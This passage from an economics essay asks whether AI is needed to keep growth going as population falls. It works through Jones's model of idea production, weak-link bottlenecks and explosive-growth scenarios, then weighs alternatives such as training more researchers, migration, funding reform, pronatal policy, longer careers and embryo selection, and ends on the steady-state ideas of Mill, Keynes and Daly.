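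A 5 percent narrower range is a small loss if AI greatly increases the amount of research. The narrowing would matter more if growth depends on opening new fields as old ones are exhausted, which the data on research productivity could not rule out. OpenAI's October manuscripts span many areas of mathematics, but as far as outsiders can tell, most of them answer questions that people had already asked.

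### Will judgement and taste remain human?

Researchers use "taste" to mean a sense of which problems matter and which approaches are likely to work. Taste will probably be hard to automate. Developers train AI models by rewarding success, and a computer can check whether a proof is valid or a program runs faster, but not whether a question was worth asking, which may take people decades to find out. The agents in the NeurIPS projects also failed at judgement despite having plenty of time and money left, so more of either might not have helped.

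Another reason concerns the purpose of research. The mathematician William Thurston wrote that mathematicians produce "human understanding" (quoted in Collas 2026). On that view, a correct proof that nobody can follow is unfinished. The number theorist Frank Calegari, who severely criticised the October manuscripts, expects that choosing worthwhile problems may come to matter more than producing proofs (news.at's *Mathematik und KI*). This argument applies better to pure mathematics than to economic growth, because a new drug can save lives even if nobody understands how the AI found it.

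Anthropic, by contrast, argues that AI models may acquire research taste, just as they learned to explain jokes and reason about what other people believe after first failing at both. As early evidence, the company took 129 moments when its researchers had pursued an unhelpful direction and asked its models what they would have done next. Claude Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51 percent of the time, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time. This doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the company deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly and used another Claude model as the judge. The improvement between the two models is more informative.

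Kirgis and colleagues' results also give this side some support. The AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the human experts did, even though the agents failed to fix them. If AI can recognise good research, developers could use its verdicts as the reward in training. But both papers were bad, and the reviewers might reject good ones too.

AI may already be choosing some research questions. Certain problems in the October release were very specific or contradicted what experts believed. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of these problems and suggested that the model had come up with them itself. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked.

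AI systems could also need less skill at choosing problems than people do. A mathematician has to choose well because a lifetime allows serious work on perhaps a hundred problems, while a company that can try 4,000 problems with a few hours of computing each can succeed even if it chooses most of them badly. This works only where each attempt takes little time and money. A clinical trial can take years and cost tens of millions of dollars, so a medical laboratory cannot test 4,000 drugs on patients and publish only the best results.

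Anthropic argues that research would speed up even if AI never acquired taste, because people could leave everything else to machines. If choosing questions and judging answers takes a tenth of a researcher's time and AI does the rest, each researcher can direct ten times as many projects. In Jones's model, that would raise the ceiling on income but not remove it, because the number of projects would still shrink with the number of people able to direct them.

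## If AI can do research, would growth recover?

If AI could do every research task, it would need to improve only modestly each year to keep growth going while the population shrank. But even extremely capable AI might add little to growth if some tasks still needed people. Results from economic models of AI range from a growth rate that rises by half a percentage point over fifty years to explosive growth within six years.

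### How much research would AI have to supply?

Jones's equation for the growth of knowledge works the same way whether people or machines do the research. With R as total research input from both, it becomes

growth rate of A = α R^λ A^(−β)

With β at 3 and λ at 1, TFP can keep growing at 1 percent a year only if research input grows by 3 percent a year. If the number of people falls by 1 percent a year, AI has to raise research per person by about 4 percent a year, the same increase that better institutions would have had to provide. With β at 2 and λ at 3/4, the required increase is about 3.7 percent a year. These figures are calculated from Jones's equation, so their accuracy depends on how accurate the equation is.

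AI would have to take over most research fairly soon. If AI starts out doing no research, and its research is a perfect substitute for human research, unit for unit, it would have to do about 70 percent of all research after 30 years, 86 percent after 50 and 98 percent after a century.

Four percent a year is slow compared with Moore's law or with the recent rise in the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads. But the history of computing gives a reason for caution. Jones points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can invert it almost instantly.

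The calculation treats research as a single quantity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that many models of AI progress do the same, and so miss the difference between AI becoming more efficient at what it already does and AI becoming able to do more kinds of work. A shrinking population needs AI that can do more kinds of work.

### Weak links

Weak links are tasks that are hard to automate and limit total output however well the other tasks are done. How much they matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, here called ε, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When ε is below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, combine tasks in this way:

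Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((ε−1)/ε))^(ε/(ε−1))

Here Y is total output and Yᵢ is the output of task i. When ε is one half, the equation simplifies to 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …, with one term for each task. If there are two tasks and each produces 2 units, total output is 1. If the first task's output becomes unlimited, total output rises only to 2.

In general, unlimited output of tasks that make up a share s of the economy multiplies total output by

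(1/(1−s))^(ε/(1−ε))

which is simply 1/(1−s) when ε is one half. Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2 percent richer. The table applies the formula to larger shares.

| Tasks with unlimited output | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive labour (a third) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
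| Everything except the last 5% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, mostly because studies find that firms can't easily substitute machines for workers. They also cite the share of business income that goes to computers, which rose to about 4.3 percent in the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Computing power grew enormously over that time, but its price fell even faster. If firms could easily substitute computing for other inputs, they would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

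Jones gets a similar result in the published version of his essay on AI. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports his estimate that replacing all cognitive labour, this time counted as half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19 percent. The formula gives that number when ε is 0.2.

These estimates are too low because they are calculated as if everyone outside the automated tasks keeps doing what they did before. Suppose the people whom AI displaces from cognitive work move to the remaining jobs and double the labour there. With ε at 0.3 and cognitive labour at a third of the economy, the gain rises from 19 percent to 48 percent, but it still happens only once.

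Lasting growth requires machines to keep taking over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks after 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, their TFP growth up to 2023 would have been 87 percent lower. If ε is 0.1, it would have been 57 percent lower.

### If people remain essential to research

Amdahl's law, from computing, describes the strictest version of this limit, in which no task can substitute for another. If a fraction f of the work can't go any faster, speeding up the rest can make the whole at most 1/f times as fast. The forum post *AI's most important number has never been measured* applies this law to AI.

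If people still have to do a tenth of the work, as in the earlier example, research input can rise at most tenfold. A tenfold increase spread out at 4 percent a year lasts just under 60 years. After that, research input falls with the population again. For the increase to continue, the share of research that needs people has to shrink by about 4 percent a year, halving about every 17 years.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses have automated about 1.7 percent of their remaining human tasks each year since 1950, and that the computer industry automated about 4.2 percent a year between 1987 and 2017. Research would have to automate about as fast as the computer industry did. If tasks can partly substitute for one another (ε = 0.3), 2.8 percent a year is enough, which is still well above the average for business.

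The automation rates are uncertain. The two economists had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rates are half as high, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people drops from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

### Two simulations

Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which better technology leads to more automation of both research and production, and automation speeds up the discovery of better technology. They run the simulation once with machines improving at the pace of American business as a whole, and once with machines everywhere improving as fast as they have in the computer industry.

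In the first simulation, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. The results for the next 75 years are almost the same whether machines can eventually do every task or 3 percent of tasks will always need people.

In the second simulation, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and reaches almost 10 percent by 2040. Growth in the model speeds up without limit, so income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, which is impossible in a real economy. In a newer run that Jones presented in May 2026, growth is 13 percent by 2040. But if 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth in both simulations eventually falls to about half a percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work.

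Neither simulation has a shrinking population. Both assume that it grows by 1 percent a year. What would happen otherwise depends on the strength of the feedback between technology and automation, which they call Φ. In the case where people's share of tasks dwindles towards zero without ever reaching it, and Φ is below 1, long-run growth in income per person is

Φn/(1−Φ)

where n is population growth. Φ is 0.95 in the first simulation, so growth would eventually reach 19 percent a year, though only after a very long time. With a constant population, the same formula gives zero. AI that continued past patterns of automation would therefore leave growth dependent on births. In the second simulation Φ is about 2, and growth explodes even if the population is constant.

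### The case for explosive growth

Economists who take explosive growth seriously argue from the fact that firms can build more machines but not more workers. Without more workers to use them, each extra machine adds less output than the last. If machines could do every task, output would rise in proportion to the number of machines. In Jones and Tonetti's model, capital is worth 2.5 years' output, a fifth of output goes into new capital, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, so capital grows by 3 percent a year. If machines did everything, output would also grow by 3 percent a year, even without new people or ideas. Designs that doubled what each machine produced would raise growth to 11 percent.

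The economists Trammell and Korinek reviewed this literature and conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough alone. Automating production may therefore do as much as automating research to end growth's dependence on population.

Better technology can also mean more research. If R rises in step with A, the growth rate becomes αA^(λ−β), so growth accelerates when λ is larger than β. With β at 3 for the whole economy, growth doesn't accelerate. But Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips imply a β of only about 0.2. If AI did all the research on chips, and better chips meant proportionately more AI, progress in chips would accelerate.

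*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models fields like these as a network, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. In this model, growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5 percent of other research produces an explosion within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent it as long as automation advances fast enough.

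In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, Forethought, the research organisation where Tom Davidson works, gives about a 50 percent chance that the feedback loop from AI improving its own software would be enough to keep AI progress accelerating. The odds are 65 percent for the loop from AI improving chip technology and 80 percent for the loop from AI expanding chip production. These estimates are about AI progress, which could accelerate for some time before the rest of the economy did.

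### What the two sides disagree about

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts make different forecasts mainly because they disagree about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

The answer depends partly on when AI can do physical work. Jones and Tonetti write that people will probably keep doing some jobs for at least several more decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through the night or rewiring an old building. The Bayesian Investor blogger expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these jobs that growth requires, and predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The blogger attributes almost all of the disagreement with Jones to when general-purpose robots will arrive. The blogger expects them around the end of this decade, while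 in Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation they arrive in the 2040s or later. Once they arrive, the blogger expects limits such as energy to matter more than labour.

Another question is whether research can target the bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, replies that the scarcest tasks would be the most profitable to automate, so companies would direct research at them. The model also has no separate category of ideas that improve AI itself, and no digital workers that a company could multiply by buying computers. Coey also doubts that parameters estimated from the last forty years will still hold once AI helps scientists search and combine earlier work.

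These are fair objections to the first simulation, whose data end in 2023 at the latest and so contain almost nothing about today's AI. They are weaker against the second, which already assumes that care homes and building sites automate as fast as chip-making did. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes, and Jones expects AI to change the world much more over thirty years than the internet did. In both sides' models, growth explodes once machines can do everything. The two sides disagree about how soon that will happen and whether it ever will.

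### Evidence from software

Programming is the work that AI has changed most, so bottlenecks should show up there first. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases of software by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

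Amdahl's law can reproduce these numbers. If writing code is 36 percent of the work of producing a release, and the rest goes no faster, then coding 2.8 times as fast yields 30 percent more releases. Even instant coding would yield only 56 percent more. The comparison is rough, because the 180 percent increase is the top of a range and more code isn't always more useful code. Teams may also learn to test and review software with AI, which would speed up the rest of the work. The downloads are more worrying, because people can use only so much new software, however quickly it is tested.

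The gains might appear later in national statistics than in studies of individual workers. Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* in March 2026 that they were beginning to appear in newly revised figures, but the Federal Reserve studies described earlier mostly credited other causes.

### Experiments, trials and regulation

Research in most sciences also depends on physical processes that take time. Cells have to grow, and a trial of a drug meant to prevent heart attacks has to follow patients for years. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises work by Benjamin Jones in which any steps of the research process that are hard to improve limit what AI can add. Charles Jones accepts this limit but thinks AI can ease it. In *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), a talk at the San Francisco Fed, he noted that AI can help to design experiments, evaluate them and choose the next one.

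Slow experiments delay each discovery, but they don't necessarily reduce the number of discoveries a year, because laboratories can run many trials at once if they have the money and the patients. A shrinking population would make patients scarcer, but only gradually. Only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials reaches the market, so AI that doubled the success rate by choosing better candidates would double the number of new drugs from the same number of trials.

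Regulation is a limit that people can change. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, because governments treated the vaccines as urgent. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a more optimistic view, that rules may slow AI's spread in medicine and law, but automated AI researchers would soon solve the remaining bottlenecks. That is plausible for technical problems such as clumsy robots, but faster research can't make a legislature pass a law or make a five-year trial show its results in one year.

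### What bottlenecks mean for a delay

If bottlenecks are stronger, AI would raise growth less, and the world would lose less by waiting for it. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, several decades of accelerating automation add 13 percent to income by 2060, so delaying AI by a few years would forgo only part of that gain. Research would also still need people, so a falling population would continue to slow growth even with AI.

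If the bottlenecks are weak, AI could replace the missing researchers many times over, and each year of delay would mean a large loss of output. Most of that loss would come from postponing explosive growth, and it would be about as large if the population were rising. An advocate of AI therefore can't use forecasts of explosive growth to estimate the loss from a delay and then attribute that loss to falling births.

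Population decline matters most if AI is strong enough to prevent a growth slowdown but not to cause a growth explosion. In his San Francisco talk, Jones described a case where growth would slow without AI but could continue at 2 percent for perhaps another 50 years with it. The 13 percent figure would then understate AI's value, because it compares AI with steady growth that the economy could not have sustained without AI.

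Jones argues that weak links may bring harm from AI sooner even as they hold back the gains, because damage to a single link can have severe consequences. An AI that excelled only at software might add little to overall growth but could still help someone break into the financial system.

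## Is AI the only remedy?

Civilization needs AI only if nothing else can supply enough research. Countries could instead train more scientists, let more of them move to better laboratories, fund them differently, encourage births or keep people working longer. Some opponents of AI would like to make people more intelligent. Countries could also get more out of existing AI without building anything more powerful. Each remedy can be judged by how much research it could add, how soon, and how good the evidence is.

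### How long a one-time gain lasts

Most of these remedies raise research input once, while a shrinking population lowers it every year. If the population falls by 1 percent a year, research per person has to rise by 1 percent a year to keep total research constant. To keep TFP growing by 1 percent a year, research per person has to rise by about 4 percent a year, according to Jones's equation. A remedy that multiplies research per person by k can therefore meet the first goal for ln k/0.01 years and the second for ln k/0.04 years.

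| Research per person rises | Years of constant research | Years of 1% TFP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 34 | 8 |
| 2-fold | 69 | 17 |
| 3-fold | 110 | 27 |
| 4-fold | 139 | 35 |
| 7-fold | 195 | 49 |
| 10-fold | 230 | 58 |

Keeping research constant is easier than keeping growth constant, but growth would slow. Over the 110 years that a tripling could sustain that level of research, TFP growth would fall from 1 percent a year to about a quarter of a percent, though income would still end up about 60 percent higher.

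### Training more researchers

The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, or one or two for every thousand people, according to *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021). UNESCO's figures from around 2020 show roughly 9,000 researchers per million people in South Korea, 5,500 in Germany, 4,500 in the United States, 1,700 in China and 260 in India. If the whole world matched the American rate, it would have about 37 million researchers, nearly four times as many as now. At the South Korean rate, it would have more than seven times as many.

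Jones considers a similar range and calculates that three times as many researchers would eventually raise income per person by 44 percent, and seven times as many by 91 percent. If half of either gain came within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth over that period.

Some of this expansion has already happened. Research employment in the United States grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 but by only 2.1 percent from 2003 to 2018, and growth slowed in other rich countries too. When Jones adds China and Russia to the rich countries, the growth rate after 2003 is 3.0 percent, almost the same as before. His equation requires that rate for TFP growth of 1 percent. He cautions that nobody knows how much Chinese research extended the world's knowledge and how much only helped China catch up.

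At 3 percent annual growth, the number of researchers would take about 44 years to rise from 10 million to 37 million. In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, Fernald and Jones (2014) similarly thought emerging economies might allow "another few decades" of rapid growth in their number. China can't supply all the additional researchers, because its working-age population is shrinking, so India and Africa would have to train many more scientists. In India, scientists, engineers and computing professionals make up less than 2 percent of the workforce, compared with more than 10 percent in Finland, Israel and Sweden, according to DevelopmentAid's *Research and innovation workforce keeps expanding across the OECD*.

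Jones attributes about 0.7 of the 2 percentage points of annual American growth since 1950 to a rising share of people working in research, but that share can't rise forever. Even if everyone became a researcher, leaving nobody to grow food, research input would be about 830 times what it is now. That would sustain total factor productivity growth of 1 percent a year for less than 170 years if the population fell by 1 percent a year.

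### Talent lost to poverty and exclusion

Ekerdt and Wu found that adding researchers usually means hiring less able ones. This matters less if many able people never get the chance to do research.

*Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2017) linked patent records to the tax records of 1.2 million American inventors. Children of the richest 1 percent of parents were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from below-median-income families. Among 40-year-old inventors, 82 percent were men, and at the current rate of change women would need another 118 years to catch up. Mathematics scores at about age eight explained less than a third of the gap in invention rates between rich and poor children and almost none of the gap between boys and girls.

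Bell and colleagues argue that much of the difference comes from whether children meet inventors growing up. Among people working in Boston, those raised in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, while those raised in Minneapolis, which has many medical device makers, were especially likely to patent medical devices. Differences in inborn ability can hardly explain such a precise match. The economists estimate that if girls had as much contact with female inventors as boys have with male ones, the gender gap would be half as large.

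Bell and colleagues estimate that if every group invented at the rate of white men from high-income families, the United States would have four times as many inventors. This is an upper limit, since it assumes every child could have the advantages of the most fortunate. The new inventors would also have to leave other useful work, and Bell and colleagues don't know which policies would work. Jones cites an estimate by Jean-Felix Brouillette that removing only the barriers facing women could add up to 0.3 percentage points a year to American growth over the next century.

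*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) compares similarly talented people across countries, using scores from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students. It follows 4,710 contestants from 1981 to 2000. Contestants from low-income countries went on to publish 34 percent fewer mathematics papers than contestants from rich countries with the same score, and received 56 percent fewer citations. Closing the gap between richer and poorer countries would raise all contestants' total papers by 10 percent and total citations by 17 percent.

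That is a small gain, but Agarwal and Gaule call their estimate of the disadvantage a lower bound. Teenagers who reach the Olympiad have already overcome most of the obstacles that stop a poor child from becoming a mathematician, and the comparison leaves out children who never got that far.

### Moving to where research is more productive

A scientist may achieve more in a country with better laboratories and colleagues. *Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023) found that Olympiad contestants who moved to the United States were up to six times as productive as those who moved elsewhere, even after allowing for their scores. About two thirds of the most talented young people in developing countries wanted to study in the United States as undergraduates, but only a quarter did, often because they couldn't afford it. A rough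 calculation suggests that removing the constraints on immigration could raise the world's scientific output from future cohorts by up to 50 percent.

The true effect is probably smaller, because American universities choose the applicants they expect to do best, and a teenage test score captures only part of what they see. Following the same people before and after they move gives better evidence. Marginal Revolution's *A Galt's Gulch for Talent* (2025) reports the economist Marta Prato's finding that inventors patent 33 percent more a year after they migrate, and that the collaborators they leave behind patent 16 percent more. But *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers* (2025) finds that most Indian scientists who moved abroad soon published at about the same rate as those who had stayed. The clearest gains were among people who had published less than one paper a year before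 moving to the United States or the European Union. Counting papers may miss improvements in quality.

National effects look modest too. In *The global race for talent*, Prato (2025) fitted a model to her data. In that model, doubling the American H-1B visa programme for skilled workers raises long-run growth in both the United States and the European Union by 4 percent, which would turn growth of 1 percent a year into 1.04 percent. Migration is still one of the quickest remedies, since the researchers are already trained and governments need only let them in.

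### Funding and rules

Better institutions could also make existing researchers more productive. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso studied biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity that funds people instead of specific projects and tolerates early failure. The Hughes biologists published 39 percent more papers than similarly accomplished scientists who had won early-career prizes, and 96 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations. They also had more flops. But the charity hand-picks its scientists, so some of the difference may reflect its skill at choosing them. A system that suits a few hundred outstanding biologists also may not suit other researchers.

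More money alone seems to help less. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, compared applicants who narrowly won a grant from the US National Institutes of Health with those who narrowly missed one. Winning increased publications over the next five years by only about 7 percent, partly because many of the unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere.

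Rules about who may use a discovery can affect how much research builds on it. The company Celera sequenced some human genes before the public Human Genome Project did, and restricted access to its data for up to two years. Heidi Williams's *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013) found that these genes later attracted 20 to 30 percent less research and product development than genes the public project had sequenced first.

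Such reforms can take effect within a few years, well before a child born today could start a PhD. If every scientist gained the same 39 percent as the charity's biologists, the gain would offset 33 years of population decline at 1 percent a year, but it would sustain TFP growth of 1 percent a year for only 8 years.

### Paying for more births

Paying parents to have children usually produces some additional births, but the cost per additional birth varies widely. From 1988 to 1997, Quebec paid up to C$8,000 for a third or later child. The economist Kevin Milligan estimated that this raised fertility by 12 percent on average, and by 25 percent among families eligible for the full amount. He put the cost at about C$15,000 per additional birth. Australia introduced a A$3,000 bonus for every baby in 2004, which Drago and colleagues estimated cost at least A$124,000 per additional birth.

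The Australian cost is so high because the government paid for every baby, while the estimate implies that only about one in 41 would not have been born otherwise. The true share may be even lower if the money led some parents to have a planned child sooner. South Korea has spent more than $200 billion trying to raise its birth rate since 2006, yet fertility has fallen from about 1.1 children per woman to about 0.8. It might have fallen further without the spending.

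France is the most encouraging case for family policy. According to Macroeconomic Policy Nexus' *Pronatalism as Macroeconomic Policy*, the demographer Lyman Stone argues that French family policies have added 5 to 10 million people over 80 years. That is roughly 7 to 15 percent of the present population. But French fertility is still about 1.6 children per woman, so the policies have slowed the decline without preventing it.

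Raising the birth rate is an expensive way to get more research. DevelopmentAid reports that research staff, including technicians, make up about 1.6 percent of employment in rich countries, so it takes more than 60 additional births to produce one additional research worker a generation later. At the Australian price per additional birth, each additional research worker would cost nearly A$8 million. The other children would also be valuable, for reasons unrelated to TFP.

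A lasting return to replacement fertility could remove the ceiling on income, because the population would eventually stop shrinking. But to keep total factor productivity growing by 1 percent a year through births alone, the population would have to grow by 3 percent a year, which takes more than five children per woman.

### Longer careers

If researchers who start at 30 retired at 75 instead of 65, each would spend 45 years in research instead of 35, a gain of 29 percent. That would offset about 25 years of population decline at 1 percent a year. The gain could also start almost at once, because the researchers are already working. In 1994, American universities lost the right to force professors to retire at 70, and many more professors stayed on past that age.

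The additional years may be less productive. Bell and colleagues find that inventors most often obtain their highest-impact patents in their mid-forties. Older scientists can also hold a field back. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied what happened when eminent biologists died while still active. Scientists who had never worked with them went on to publish about 8 percent more papers in their fields, and these papers were unusually likely to be highly cited.

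Medicine that kept people healthy and inventive for centuries could be an alternative to AI, because deaths would no longer shrink the population much. But no such medicine exists, and finding it would take a lot of research.

### More intelligent people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI and has proposed making people smarter in the meantime. He hopes smarter people could work out how to build AI safely, but they could also do other research.

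The technique closest to practical use is embryo selection. Parents using in-vitro fertilisation (IVF) have several embryos tested and implant the one with the highest IQ predicted from its DNA. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani and colleagues, 2019) estimated that, with the genetic predictors then available, this would gain about 2.5 IQ points over an average embryo. Shulman and Bostrom calculated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten embryos could gain about 11.5 points if the predictors became much better.

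Small changes in average IQ have large effects at the extremes. If embryo selection raised every child's IQ by 2.5 points, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would be about 1.7 times as large. With a gain of 11.5 points, it would be more than nine times as large. But IVF accounts for fewer than 3 percent of American births, so the effect would be tiny unless far more parents used it. No one has yet followed children selected as embryos for IQ into adulthood, and a high IQ does not guarantee good research.

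Children selected in 2030 would start doing research in the late 2050s, which is slow but still well before the UN expects the world's population to start falling. The larger difficulty is that research per person would have to more than triple with every generation to sustain TFP growth of 1 percent.

### AI short of the frontier

Most proposals to delay AI would stop companies from building more capable general systems but let scientists keep using specialised systems and existing models. AlphaFold, a specialised system from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins, had produced predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins by 2022, about a thousand times as many as biologists had determined by experiment over half a century. Its developers won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The number of new medicines has not risen in proportion, because knowing a protein's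 shape is only an early step towards a drug.

Existing general models can help with many more steps, and scientists have barely had time to adapt to them. If the models eventually did two thirds of research work and people did the rest, each researcher could achieve up to three times as much. A threefold gain would keep total research constant through 110 years of population decline, or keep TFP growing by 1 percent a year for 27 years. Nobody has measured the true share across science, and the failure of agents to produce acceptable machine-learning papers suggests that it varies greatly between fields.

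Models frozen at today's abilities would still get cheaper and easier to use, but Jones and Tonetti's estimates for American business suggest that this does less for growth than automating new tasks. Engineers could still automate some new tasks during a delay by building laboratory robots and systems like AlphaFold for other fields. It is unclear how far a collection of narrow systems could replace a general one.

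An advocate may reply that these systems are also AI, so civilization still needs AI. That may be true, but it is not a reason to oppose a delay that leaves these systems in use.

### Gaining time and sustaining growth

Frontier AI is clearly not the only way to delay stagnation by decades. Suppose the world reached the American share of researchers (3.7-fold), reformed its institutions (1.4-fold), lengthened careers (1.3-fold) and used existing AI well enough to double what each researcher does. Research per person would then rise more than 13-fold. If the population fell by 1 percent a year, that would keep total research constant for about 260 years, or keep TFP growing by 1 percent a year for about 65 years. The calculation is optimistic, since some of the new researchers would be less able and some reforms would fail. But reaching the American share of researchers would by itself keep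 total research constant for about 130 years.

Advocates of AI have a better argument that people are more likely to build AI than to adopt the other remedies. Governments have known for decades that children's talent goes to waste and that grant systems discourage risk, but they have changed little. Companies build AI without waiting for legislative reform because they expect to profit from it. However, China also trained millions of scientists without needing to be persuaded, and India has similar reasons to do so.

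A lasting return to replacement fertility would be enough to keep incomes from hitting a ceiling. No government has shown how to achieve this, but it requires no new technology, so "only AI" is too strong here as well. The claim is most plausible if the goal is indefinite growth at roughly today's rate, because every other remedy either stops working eventually or requires very large families forever. AI could sustain that growth, but only if it eventually does research without depending on a shrinking number of people.

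## Would a civilization with little or no growth be acceptable?

The best-known defenders of a world without growth imagine a stable population and technology that keeps improving, whereas the argument for AI concerns a population that shrinks until discoveries nearly stop. Critics of a no-growth world mostly worry about incomes that stop rising, and the evidence for their worries is mixed.

### Four conditions

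Both sides use words such as "stagnation" and "decline" for four different conditions:

- **Slow growth in income per person**, as in Japan since the early 1990s.
- **Constant income per person**, as in Italy, where it was about the same in 2019 as in 2000.
- **A stable population**, in which births and immigration just make up for deaths and emigration.
- **A shrinking population**, as in China today.

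Population, living standards and total output can rise or fall in almost any combination. In Jones's model, if ideas get harder to find and the population falls by 1 percent a year, after a century there are 37 percent as many people, each 43 percent richer, and total output has fallen by about half. Whether that century was modest progress or a disaster depends on whether it is judged by living standards or total output.

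### Mill and Keynes

Many early economists, including Adam Smith, thought that ordinary workers could live well only while the economy was growing. Mill disagreed in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He expected capital and population to stop growing eventually, and thought this stationary state would be "a very considerable improvement on our present condition". People would no longer have to struggle to get ahead of one another. Invention would continue, but machines would shorten the working day instead of supporting a larger population. He had rich countries in mind and wrote that poor ones still needed to produce more.

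Mill assumed that couples would choose to limit the size of their families, that governments would spread property more evenly (for example, by capping inheritances), and that technology would keep improving. In Jones's model, technology keeps improving if the population is constant but not if it keeps shrinking.

Constant income is also compatible with progress in Mill's sense. The Niskanen Center's *Is dynamism doomed* points out that productivity can keep rising while income stays flat, if people work less. If output per hour grew by 1 percent a year and people took the whole gain as free time, a 40-hour week would shrink to 20 hours in 70 years.

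In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years, which requires growth of 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. People would then have solved "the economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, and might work 15 hours a week. He assumed no important wars and no important increase in population.

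Keynes forecast income well, as British and American income per person has risen roughly fivefold since 1930, but he forecast leisure poorly. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames inequality for the shortfall in leisure, since the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. Keynes himself suggested another possible reason. Growth can meet absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, but relative needs, which people satisfy only by outdoing their neighbours, may be endless.

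Keynes was also defending rest after a long period of growth. He told his readers they would have to put up with greed for at least another century, because only accumulation could bring abundance. His argument applies far better to a rich country today than to a poor one.

### Daly's steady state

The economist Herman Daly, who later worked at the World Bank, thought that growth had to stop for physical reasons. The economy is part of a finite Earth, and everything people make uses up concentrated energy and materials and eventually turns into waste. Technology can reduce this cost but can't abolish it. Daly (1974), in *The Economics of the Steady State*, therefore proposed holding the population and the stock of physical goods constant, at a level that nature could support for a long time. He called the flow from raw materials to waste "throughput", and defined progress with an equation:

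service / throughput = (service / stock) × (stock / throughput)

Service here means the satisfaction people get from their goods. If cars last twice as long, maintaining the same number of cars takes half the throughput. If sharing also doubles the transport each car provides, service per unit of throughput rises fourfold with no increase in the number of cars.

Daly did not object to new technology, though he thought it likely that the human stomach and nervous system limit how much satisfaction people can get from a fixed stock of goods. Discoveries made by AI could count as progress in his sense if data centres stayed within resource limits. His argument is weakest where it infers economic limits from physical ones. GDP measures value rather than weight, so a better medicine can raise it without using more material.

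Daly (2010) wrote in *From a Failed-Growth Economy to a Steady-State Economy* that a steady state is incompatible with continuous decline as well as continuous growth. In *Steady State Economy*, Daly (2008) compared a growth economy that stops growing to an aeroplane that tries to hover and crashes. He wanted an economy designed to stay in one place, like a helicopter. So he would not have regarded an economy that stalled by accident as a success.

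Herman Daly's 1974 design for a steady-state economy was intrusive, with tradable birth licences, auctioned quotas for extracting resources, and minimum and maximum incomes. Most countries no longer need licences to stop their populations growing. Keeping a population constant, as Daly proposed, would now mean raising births, and he left no plan for that.

### Degrowth

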